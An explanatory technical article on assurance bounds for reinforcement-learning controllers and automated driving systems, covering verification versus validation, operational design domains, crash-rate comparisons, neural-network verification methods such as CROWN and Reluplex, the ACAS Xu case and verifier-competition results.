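# Formal verification and test-based assurance bounds for reinforcement learning and autonomous driving systems

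## What an assurance bound claims and the definitions it needs

An assurance bound is a justified limit on how badly a system can perform, for a stated measure and under stated conditions. One example is the claim that a car's cruise controller always keeps at least two metres from the vehicle ahead, provided the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than a given rate. Another is that, at 95% confidence, a fleet of driverless taxis has at most three reportable crashes per million kilometres. Engineers want assurance bounds for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score. They also want them for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver.

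Formal verification specialists prove mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a precisely stated property. Test engineers run the system many times, on tracks or in simulation, and draw statistical conclusions from the results. Operators and regulators count crashes on public roads. Manufacturers then assemble the evidence they have into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A proof and a crash count seldom concern the same claim, so any comparison between them has to start with the exact wording of each claim.

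### A controller that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control is one of the simplest driving controllers. SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, *J3016* (2021), places it at Level 1 on a scale that runs up to Level 5, because it controls speed and following distance while a human does the rest of the driving.

Suppose the controller reads the gap to the vehicle ahead (d), the car's own speed (v) and the other vehicle's speed (u) ten times a second, and sets an acceleration (a) each time. The policy is the rule that turns these readings into an acceleration, a = π(d, v, u). An engineer could write a policy by hand, such as braking if the gap is shorter than the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds and speeding up gently otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numbers that are adjusted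 during training.

Training needs a reward, a score for each step. A designer might give points for staying near the target gap, subtract a few for harsh braking and subtract 1,000 for a collision. The training algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected total, which is a weak guarantee of safety. Suppose policy A never collides and earns 500 points a trip. Policy B follows more closely, earns 501 points a trip before any collision penalty, and collides once in 10,000 trips. The collisions lower B's average by only 0.1 points, to 500.9, so the algorithm prefers B. Ruling B out requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do, such as "d is at least 2 metres at all times".

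The policy's commands also affect its future inputs. After a tenth of a second, the gap is d + 0.1(u − v) and the speed is v + 0.1a, and the policy reads these values next. Engineers call the policy and its surroundings together the closed loop. If the policy holds a steady measured gap of 45 metres and the radar reads every gap 5 metres too long, the car settles 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead, although no single command looks wrong. A guarantee about the network's output for one input is therefore much weaker than a guarantee about following distance.

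### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, distinguish the two by what each compares. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a design and the code that implements it. Validation compares a description, or a running system, with what people need, so it always involves human judgment.

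Pezzè and Young remark that specifications contain mistakes because people write them. A cruise controller that never lets the car move can pass verification against the two-metre rule in an empty car park, but it fails validation because it can't drive the car. The rule also has a subtler flaw: if a motorcycle cuts in one metre ahead, the car violates the specification through no fault of the controller. Someone therefore has to rewrite the rule to specify how the car must respond when a vehicle cuts in.

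These mistakes matter more as the checking gets more rigorous, because a proof tool accepts whatever model and property its user supplies. In *No More Garbage In*, a lecture on formal models, Zave and Nelson (2023) called validating the model the only way to ensure that the tool's input is not garbage. Written requirements for autonomous machines are often hard to turn into a property the tool can check. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for US military test teams, lists requirements that are too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable among the main difficulties of the teams' work.

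Government documents group these activities under one phrase, "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses evaluation as the umbrella term for judging a system against documented criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and testing is one of many methods, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring something. These definitions are not settled, and NIST again asked readers how to define all four terms when it published its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026. Anyone told that a system has been through TEVV still needs to find out which criteria the evaluators used and whether anyone checked those criteria.

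### The five parts of a bound

A bound that someone could confirm or refute has five parts:

- The exact system version. This covers the software release, the network's trained parameters, the sensors and the vehicle. A change to any of them leaves the bound without support until somebody shows that the change makes no difference. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound for a related reason: the surroundings change, and some systems go on learning after release.
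- The conditions. For a proof, a list of permitted cases is enough. A statistical claim also needs to state how often each case comes up.
- The measure, such as the smallest gap during a trip or the number of crashes per million kilometres.
- The threshold, the value that the measure must stay above or below.
- The strength of the claim, which is either certainty or a stated confidence level.

A complete bound for the cruise controller might state that release 4.2, on this car with this radar, always stays more than 2 metres behind the vehicle ahead. The claim would cover dry motorways, speeds up to 130 km/h and a lead vehicle that brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and a proof would establish it for every such case.

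A 95% confidence level means that if engineers repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would yield a correct bound. It is not the probability that the bound from a particular test is correct. A formal proof gives certainty only about the mathematical model. A verification method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model it analysed. If the brakes in the model grip better than the brakes on the car, the car may still crash even though the proof is correct.

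### Every case, most cases, the average

The measure itself leaves a choice open. Let x stand for one case, meaning a starting gap, two speeds, a road surface and a pattern of braking ahead, and let m(x) be the smallest gap during the run. Engineers can then bound four different things:

- The minimum: m(x) ≥ 2 metres for every permitted x.
- A quantile: m(x) ≥ 2 metres in at least 99% of cases.
- The average: the mean of m(x) is at least 15 metres.
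- The probability of failure: m(x) falls below 2 metres in at most one case in 1,000.

The quantile and the failure probability come from the same inequality. A quantile bound fixes the share of cases and gives the gap they all achieve, while a failure-probability bound fixes the gap and gives the share of cases that fall short. The minimum and the average can lead to very different conclusions about the same controller. If a controller keeps at least 20 metres on 9,990 trips and collides on the other 10, its smallest gap per trip averages at least 19.98 metres, but the minimum over all trips is zero. The controller still meets the average and quantile bounds easily, and its failure rate on those trips, 1 in 1,000, is exactly at the failure-probability limit.

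Every one of these except the minimum depends on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the ratio found in Germany, roughly three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but a claim such as "90% accurate" is only true or false once the population is specified.

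Engineers who draw test cases at random from the population of interest can bound a failure probability or a quantile at a chosen confidence level, and more trials give a tighter bound. They can also bound the average if the measure has a known minimum and maximum. Without those limits, an extreme outcome too rare to appear in the sample could greatly change the true average.

A finite random sample alone cannot bound the true minimum over an unlimited set of cases, because for any number of trials, a failure can be rare enough that the trials would probably miss it. If a controller fails in one case in a million, 10,000 random trials have about a 99% chance of missing every failure. A billion trials would have the same chance of missing a failure that occurs in one case per hundred billion.

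Testing every case amounts to a proof, but it is rarely possible. Pezzè and Young give the example of a program that adds two 32-bit integers, which has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 585 years (the 30,000 years in their chapter is an arithmetic error). A driving scene has far more than 64 bits of input. Engineers therefore need to use knowledge about the structure of the problem to cover cases they haven't tested. For example, if they can prove that the smallest gap changes by no more than a known amount between neighbouring cases, a fine enough grid of tests also covers the cases between the grid points.

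Proof and testing also err in opposite directions. Pezzè and Young call testing optimistic, since a faulty program can pass, and call an analysis pessimistic if it can reject a correct one. Sound verification methods are usually pessimistic. They analyse a simplified model that allows more behaviours than the system has, so they can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

In falsification, engineers simulate the system repeatedly, steering it towards difficult situations, to look for a counterexample, a specific input or sequence of events in which the system violates its specification. For a controller that uses cameras and radar, as *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes, the relevant inputs are the stream of sensor observations and the starting conditions. A single genuine counterexample refutes a claim that the system meets its specification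 in every case, but it is only weak evidence against a claim that the system fails in at most one case in 10,000. A search that finds no counterexample proves neither claim. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks that are often confused: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The failure rate in a falsification search reflects how good the search is at finding failures, so it is not an estimate of the system's failure probability.

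### The operational design domain

In automated driving, the conditions of a bound are called the operational design domain (ODD). *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, by Ryan and McDermid, quotes the standard definition from J3016 in full. An ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. Manufacturers choose the ODD themselves. AVSC, an industry consortium that publishes best practices, considers it part of the product's design, shaped by both the technology and the business model.

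The main reference for writing down a domain is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (International Organization for Standardization, 2023). It arranges conditions as a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers things that stay in place: zones, types of drivable area, lane geometry and markings, road surface, signs, junctions, bridges, tunnels, and temporary structures such as road works. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, lighting and data connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. ISO asks for objective boundaries and lets those writing the domain include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. The standard is meant mainly for Levels 3 and 4, where the system drives by itself inside a limited domain, whereas a Level 5 system would have no limits to write down.

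*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns this tree into code so that software can check a domain for errors. Its template for a lane accepts a width between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and a speed limit between zero and a global cap of 30. The direction of travel has no default value, so a valid domain must state whether traffic keeps left or right. A sample domain built from the template replaces "drives in the city" with values that a test engineer can look up: Sweden, right-hand travel, clear lane markings, a lane width of 2.8 metres and a speed limit of 15.

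Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition, under which the domain includes only the conditions listed. A permissive definition includes every condition that is not explicitly excluded. The choice determines who bears the risk when a condition is overlooked. If nobody thought about smoke from a burning field, it falls outside a restrictive domain but inside a permissive one.

An ODD of this kind still lacks two things that a bound may need. The first is how often each condition occurs. A list of permitted weather does not show how often it rains, and a failure probability has no meaning without that information. Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to the tree. Experts state how common each condition is on its own and describe the dependencies between conditions as functions, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm then computes the joint distribution, from which testers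 can draw representative cases. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains. For a city street, the distribution can be no more accurate than the traffic and weather statistics used to build it.

An ODD also lacks a definition of how traffic behaves. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the University of Warwick's engineering group to amend the United Nations driving rules, rests partly on this point. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 driving behaviours for motorways, city streets and hubs, and combines each with values from the domain to produce concrete tests, such as a lane change on wet asphalt in darkness with a 50 km/h limit, which a team can set up on a track. Test teams then need a pass mark, and NIST's *Operating Envelope Specification for Assessing Automated Vehicle Performance* (2022) presents a companion to the ODD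 for this purpose, with measurements of the surroundings and acceptance criteria such as keeping an acceptable distance from obstacles.

### Leaving the domain

A bound that holds only inside the domain offers little protection unless the vehicle also responds properly at the edge. Under J3016, a Level 3 system asks a human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime, as a traffic-jam feature would when the jam clears. A Level 4 system must, without human help, reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. That may mean stopping in the lane or pulling over to the shoulder, depending on what has gone wrong. J3016 also allows the system to operate briefly outside its domain while it does this, so a bound on driving inside the domain leaves out a delicate manoeuvre.

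To detect the edge of its operational design domain, the vehicle has to compare its present surroundings, which ISO calls the current operational domain, with the written definition. Some attributes are easy to check. Satellite positioning and a map show whether the car has left the approved streets, and a rain sensor measures rainfall. Others, such as temporary road works or a police officer directing traffic, require the car to interpret a scene. ISO 34503 explicitly excludes monitoring requirements, and AVSC points out that developers' systems perceive the same variable in different ways, none of them much like a human's. Some current research applies vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses them to describe driving scenes in an extended version of the ISO vocabulary, without training them for the task.

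Any such monitor makes mistakes. If it misses one heavy downpour in fifty, the car will sometimes drive in rain for which no bound exists. A careful analyst therefore either includes the monitor in the system that the bound covers or states how often the monitor may fail.

### Domains derived from data

Experts normally write the ODD early in development, before anybody knows much about how conditions combine. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose computing it afterwards from recordings. Each recorded state xᵢ (an altitude, a speed and so on) receives a bell-shaped score

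αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

which equals 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls, and the method makes the bell wider where recordings lie close together. The scores combine into one, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)), and a condition x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ.

Christensen and colleagues use held-out recordings to choose ζ so that the probability of wrongly excluding a new in-domain sample is at most a chosen value. If engineers have examples of conditions that are definitely outside the domain, the algorithm narrows the most influential bells until each example scores below a separate, lower limit.

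The method was tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was already known, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions it admitted were in the known domain. But with a budget of 10% for wrongful exclusion, it recognised only 59% of the in-domain conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal.

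The mismatch with the 10% budget again comes from the mix of cases and doesn't violate the guarantee. The budget applies to new samples that resemble the recordings, but many of the test conditions came from across the known domain, including large parts that the recorded aircraft never visited.

The method works better than the tightest convex boundary around the data, which fills in any holes. When the team cut a region out of the vertical component's domain, the convex boundary wrongly included 55% of test points from the hole, while the new method included 4%. That fell to about 0.5% once the team supplied points from the hole as examples known to be outside the domain. Because α(x) falls gradually, it can also be used as a monitor to warn before the car or aircraft reaches the edge of the domain.

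The most important limit, which Christensen and colleagues state themselves, is that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not where driving is safe. If drivers in the recordings habitually drove too fast in fog without incident, the domain will include fast driving in fog. Christensen and colleagues offer the result as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case, which seems appropriate.

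### Turning "safe in the city" into a testable claim

In the claim "the car drives safely in the city", the operational design domain (ODD) defines "the city", but "safely" still needs a measure. For a fleet on public roads, the usual measure is the crash rate compared with that of human drivers. This requires defining a crash and exposure (the amount of driving to divide by), and choosing which human drivers to compare against.

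Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has driven 10 million kilometres, 4 million of them with a supervising driver at the wheel. It has had 60 contacts of any kind. Police recorded 20 of these, all during the 6 million unsupervised kilometres. The fleet averages 20 km/h, and the city's human drivers average 25 km/h. Police record 3 crashes per million kilometres for all drivers in the city and 1.5 for those who are sober and attentive.

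| Crash counted | Exposure | Comparison driver | Fleet's rate | Human rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-recorded | All kilometres | All drivers | 2 per million km | 3 per million km | A third fewer |
| Any contact | All kilometres | All drivers, police-recorded crashes | 6 per million km | 3 per million km | Twice as many |
| Police-recorded | Unsupervised kilometres | All drivers | 3.3 per million km | 3 per million km | 11% more |
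| Police-recorded | Hours driven | All drivers | 40 per million hours | 75 per million hours | 47% fewer |
| Police-recorded | All kilometres | Sober, attentive drivers | 2 per million km | 1.5 per million km | A third more |

Some of these comparisons are less sound than others. It is an error to compare every contact by the fleet with police-recorded crashes by humans, because people don't report most scrapes and the car's sensors log all of them. Supervised kilometres shouldn't count towards a claim about driverless cars, since the supervisor may have prevented crashes. Measuring crashes per hour makes a slow vehicle look too safe, because passengers want to cover a distance. Data can't settle whether to compare the car with the average driver or the sober one, because that depends on what society wants the car to replace. The table also counts every crash a vehicle is involved in, including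 those where somebody runs into it at a red light. Counting only the crashes the car caused would give different numbers.

A testable version of the claim might be that release 4.2 of the driving software, on one vehicle model with its present sensors and nobody at the wheel, has at most 3 police-recorded crashes per million kilometres, at 95% confidence. The claim covers mapped city-centre streets with limits up to 50 km/h and rain up to 5 mm an hour, in the mix of streets and hours that the service actually drives. The invented fleet cannot support this claim, because its unsupervised rate is 3.3. An observed rate of 2.9 would not be enough either, because an upper bound at 95% confidence lies above the observed rate, and further above it when crashes are few. Checking whether the claim holds is verification, while judging whether 3 is an acceptable number and whether police records capture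 the harm that residents care about is validation.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Even a carefully written operational design domain (ODD) can omit a condition that matters. The ISO standard acknowledges that, in all practical cases, an ODD definition will not cover every attribute or occurrence in the place where the car has to operate. A claim about streets in dry daylight can therefore hold for millions of kilometres and then fail because of a condition the definition omits.

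Ryan and McDermid think there is a more fundamental problem than forgetfulness. People write domains in human terms such as rain, fog and lane markings, whereas a neural network responds to arrays of numbers, so what is hard for a person may be easy for the network, and vice versa. One of their examples is a piece of street art that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. A more serious one is the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle's automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost track of her path as it did so, and gave the distracted safety driver no warning.

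They think adding detail to the human-written list would cover a few omissions and might create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained network to find out which conditions it actually handles, and build monitors for those it doesn't. They admit they don't yet know how feasible this is, so for now it is a research programme.

Engineers respond by treating the domain as provisional. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) assume that developers cannot foresee every situation in an open world, and they stress that this also applies to hand-programmed cars. Manufacturers should therefore monitor vehicles in the field. Evidence that a design assumption was wrong and that the risk is higher than expected should trigger a new evaluation and an update. In severe cases, manufacturers should take the fleet off the road until they have fixed the problem.

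Monitoring shortens the time that a fleet is exposed to an unlisted hazard, but it cannot help the first person who meets one, and it works only if somebody recognises the hazard from the logs. The repair also affects which existing evidence still applies. If the manufacturer only narrows the domain, for example by excluding streets with tram tracks, the software stays the same and a proof covering every case in the wider domain still holds, but the manufacturer must recalculate any crash rate for the remaining streets. If the manufacturer changes the software, it has a new system version, and its engineers must show which of the old results still apply and test the rest again.

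## Proofs about a single decision of a neural network

The most mature proof methods for neural networks deal with one decision in isolation, although a driving controller makes many decisions a second. For the cruise controller, such a proof might establish that the network always commands braking when the gap is between 5 and 10 metres and the car is faster than the vehicle ahead. The proof covers every combination of gap and speeds that meets these conditions, including untested ones, but it does not cover what happens after the command.

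### Stating the problem

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe each problem of this kind with a network f, which turns an input x into an output f(x), a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The property holds if

f(x) ∉ Y for every x in X,

and a counterexample is an x in X whose output lies in Y. In the braking example, X contains the permitted combinations of gap and speeds, and Y contains every acceleration of zero or more.

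Many published properties concern robustness. For these properties, X contains one recorded input and every input close to it, such as a photograph and all versions of it in which each pixel may be slightly lighter or darker. Y contains every output that corresponds to a different decision. A robustness proof shows that the decision is the same for every input in X, but not that the decision is correct.

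Most of the networks consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, then adds the products and a constant to get a number z. It then usually applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A neuron is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. If the same neurons were active for every input in X, the network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. Verification is difficult because different inputs in X activate different neurons.

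### Bounding the output

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two neurons and takes an input x between −1 and 1. The first term equals x when x is positive, the second equals −x when x is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. The output is therefore the absolute value of x, and its maximum is 1. If any output above 1.5 is unsafe, this network never produces an unsafe output, and the task is to prove that without trying every x.

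The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a range of possible values through the layers. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other, and interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons read the same x. Verification researchers call such a range an over-approximation because it contains every output the network can produce and some that it can't.

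If the computed range does not overlap the unsafe outputs Y, the property holds. If the range lies entirely inside Y, every input in X is a counterexample. Here the range from 0 to 2 lies only partly inside Y, so the calculation does not determine whether the property holds.

Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover all of X, which completes the proof. This procedure is called branch and bound. A tool computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are inconclusive, and repeats until it has proved every piece safe or found a counterexample. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a neuron, treating the active and inactive cases separately.

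Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces the fixed range for each neuron with two straight lines, one above the neuron's function and one below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. That gives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel and the bound is exact, without any splitting. The lower line αz can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because it never exceeds ReLU(z) in that range. Slope 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other gives only y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give the exact bound y ≥ 0.

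*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool α,β-CROWN, which builds on this idea. It adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks, and uses the information from each split on a neuron to refine them. It also runs on graphics processors. Larger networks still require splitting, because the gaps between the lines and the true functions tend to grow from layer to layer.

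### Searching for a violating input

The other main approach treats the network as a system of equations and uses a constraint solver to look for a solution in which x lies in X and f(x) lies in Y. A solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU. The algorithm gives each neuron two variables, its value before ReLU and its value after, and allows them to temporarily violate the ReLU relation during the search.

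Katz and colleagues demonstrate it on the same two-neuron network. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 produces a y between 0.5 and 1:

1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too small. The algorithm raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the neurons' outputs, the algorithm raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 as well.
3. That neuron now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which violates ReLU. The algorithm raises its input to 0.5.
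4. The neuron's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

All the constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is the answer. The algorithm never had to consider the active and inactive cases separately.

No series of repairs can produce an x between −1 and 1 for which y exceeds 1.5. In the experiments, the algorithm split on a neuron, considering its active and inactive cases separately, after repairing it five times. If the first neuron is active, x is at least 0, the second neuron is inactive and y = x. If the first neuron is inactive, y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so no counterexample exists.

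Marzari and colleagues classify Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, as sound and complete. A complete method always reaches an answer if given unlimited time and memory. Interval arithmetic alone is incomplete, as the two-neuron network showed, but bound propagation becomes complete for ReLU networks if the tool can keep splitting. Current tools often combine these approaches. NeuralSAT uses output bounds inside a logic solver, and α,β-CROWN uses an integer-programming solver for smaller networks.

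### Why the worst case is exponential

Each neuron that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Most of these combinations never occur. In the two-neuron network, for instance, no x makes both neurons active. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened bounds determined whether each remaining neuron was active or inactive.

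No known method can rely on such shortcuts for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, by showing how to turn a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

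1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))),

which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Adding up n clauses gives n only if all of them are satisfied, and extra neurons can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and through them on every problem in the class NP. Nobody has found an algorithm that does this, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. All known complete methods can take exponentially long.

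Many cases are easy even though the worst case is hard. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from puzzles of this kind, with 2 to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all 100.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when and how sharply to turn. Its developers computed the advice by solving a Markov decision process, the mathematical model of sequential decisions that also underlies reinforcement learning. They stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers then trained networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

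The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees a second). The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

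Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, one of which requires a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. X is a box of distances, angles and speeds that fit this description, and Y contains the outputs where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Engineers had tested the lookup table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A proof covers every encounter in the box, but whether a series of such turns keeps the two aircraft apart depends on how the aircraft fly afterwards.

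In 2017, Reluplex proved the straight-ahead property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about 11 minutes per network. Other properties took much longer. One took 50 hours for a single network, and Reluplex ran out of time on another property. The time also depended heavily on the size of X. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice was stable around one input when each of its values could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

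The violations it found had different causes. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for distant, slow aircraft, and it failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the specification, which is a matter of validation. In another case, the counterexample showed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

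By 2026, three tools could solve all 186 combinations of network and property in the competition's version of ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN needed only a few seconds for most of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. α,β-CROWN took 0.4 seconds to find a counterexample to the property on which Reluplex had run out of time.

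### The verifier competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100.

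*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second among seven tools. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track, and α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and no penalties in the main track. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

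The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. That figure depends heavily on the mix. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers on which the winner solved everything. Without it the share falls to 91%. The sizes of the networks, and the properties checked on them, are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Cases covered by one property | Solved by the winner |
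|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | A box around numerical encodings of one sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A range of encounters between two aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One small image, with tiny changes to its pixels | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | One small image, with small changes to its pixels | 160 of 200 |
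| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | One photograph, with changes to between one and all of its pixels | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, the image classifier in the last row, has over a hundred million parameters, but its properties are narrow. Each of the 18 properties states that the label of one particular photograph stays the same under specified pixel changes. Some allow a single pixel to change and others allow all of them. A proof doesn't cover another photograph of the same object or the same scene from another angle. An ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of situations that a pilot would recognise, such as the other aircraft being straight ahead. Such a property is easier to verify with five inputs than with 150,528, and much easier to write as a range of distances and angles than as a set of pixel values.

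The vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models, have two or three layers and classify 60% to 62% of unaltered images correctly. Each property allows every pixel value to change by 1/255 of the full scale, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The benchmark excludes images that a simple bound method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the 123 successes don't measure how often the networks are robust.

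Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both correctly classified and robust to changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were proved correct and robust.

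### Checking the verifier

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. The organisers have no comparable test for a report that a property holds, so they treat the report as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

The vision transformer benchmark shows the weakness of this rule. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it incurred ten penalties elsewhere in the main track. The benchmark's designers had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so false claims would be hard to detect. The result needs independent confirmation.

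One benchmark addresses the problem by hiding counterexamples that standard searches are likely to miss. The winner solved 59 of the benchmark's 60 instances and received a penalty on the other, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. A better remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, a result of "the property holds" depends partly on a large and complicated program having no relevant bug.

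### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

A verifier normally stops at the first counterexample, but an engineer who wants to repair a policy needs to know how many more there are and where they lie. Suppose any output above 0.8 is unsafe in the two-neuron network. A verifier might return only x = 0.9, although the unsafe inputs run from −1 to −0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, a fifth of the input range.

Methods that compute this set, {x in X : f(x) in Y}, use branch and bound but continue after finding the first violation. They sort pieces of X into safe and unsafe and split the undecided ones further. An exact answer is a collection of many-sided shapes, often so many that the computer runs out of memory. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas ordinary verification only needs to determine whether a violation exists.

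Approximate methods are much faster. Marzari and colleagues compare four methods on VCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend:

| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

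PREMAP computes guaranteed bounds on the region, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use random sampling, so their guarantees hold only with a stated probability. The speed advantage varies with the task. On the harder Dubins rejoin problem, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79% of the region, and RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to find 90%.

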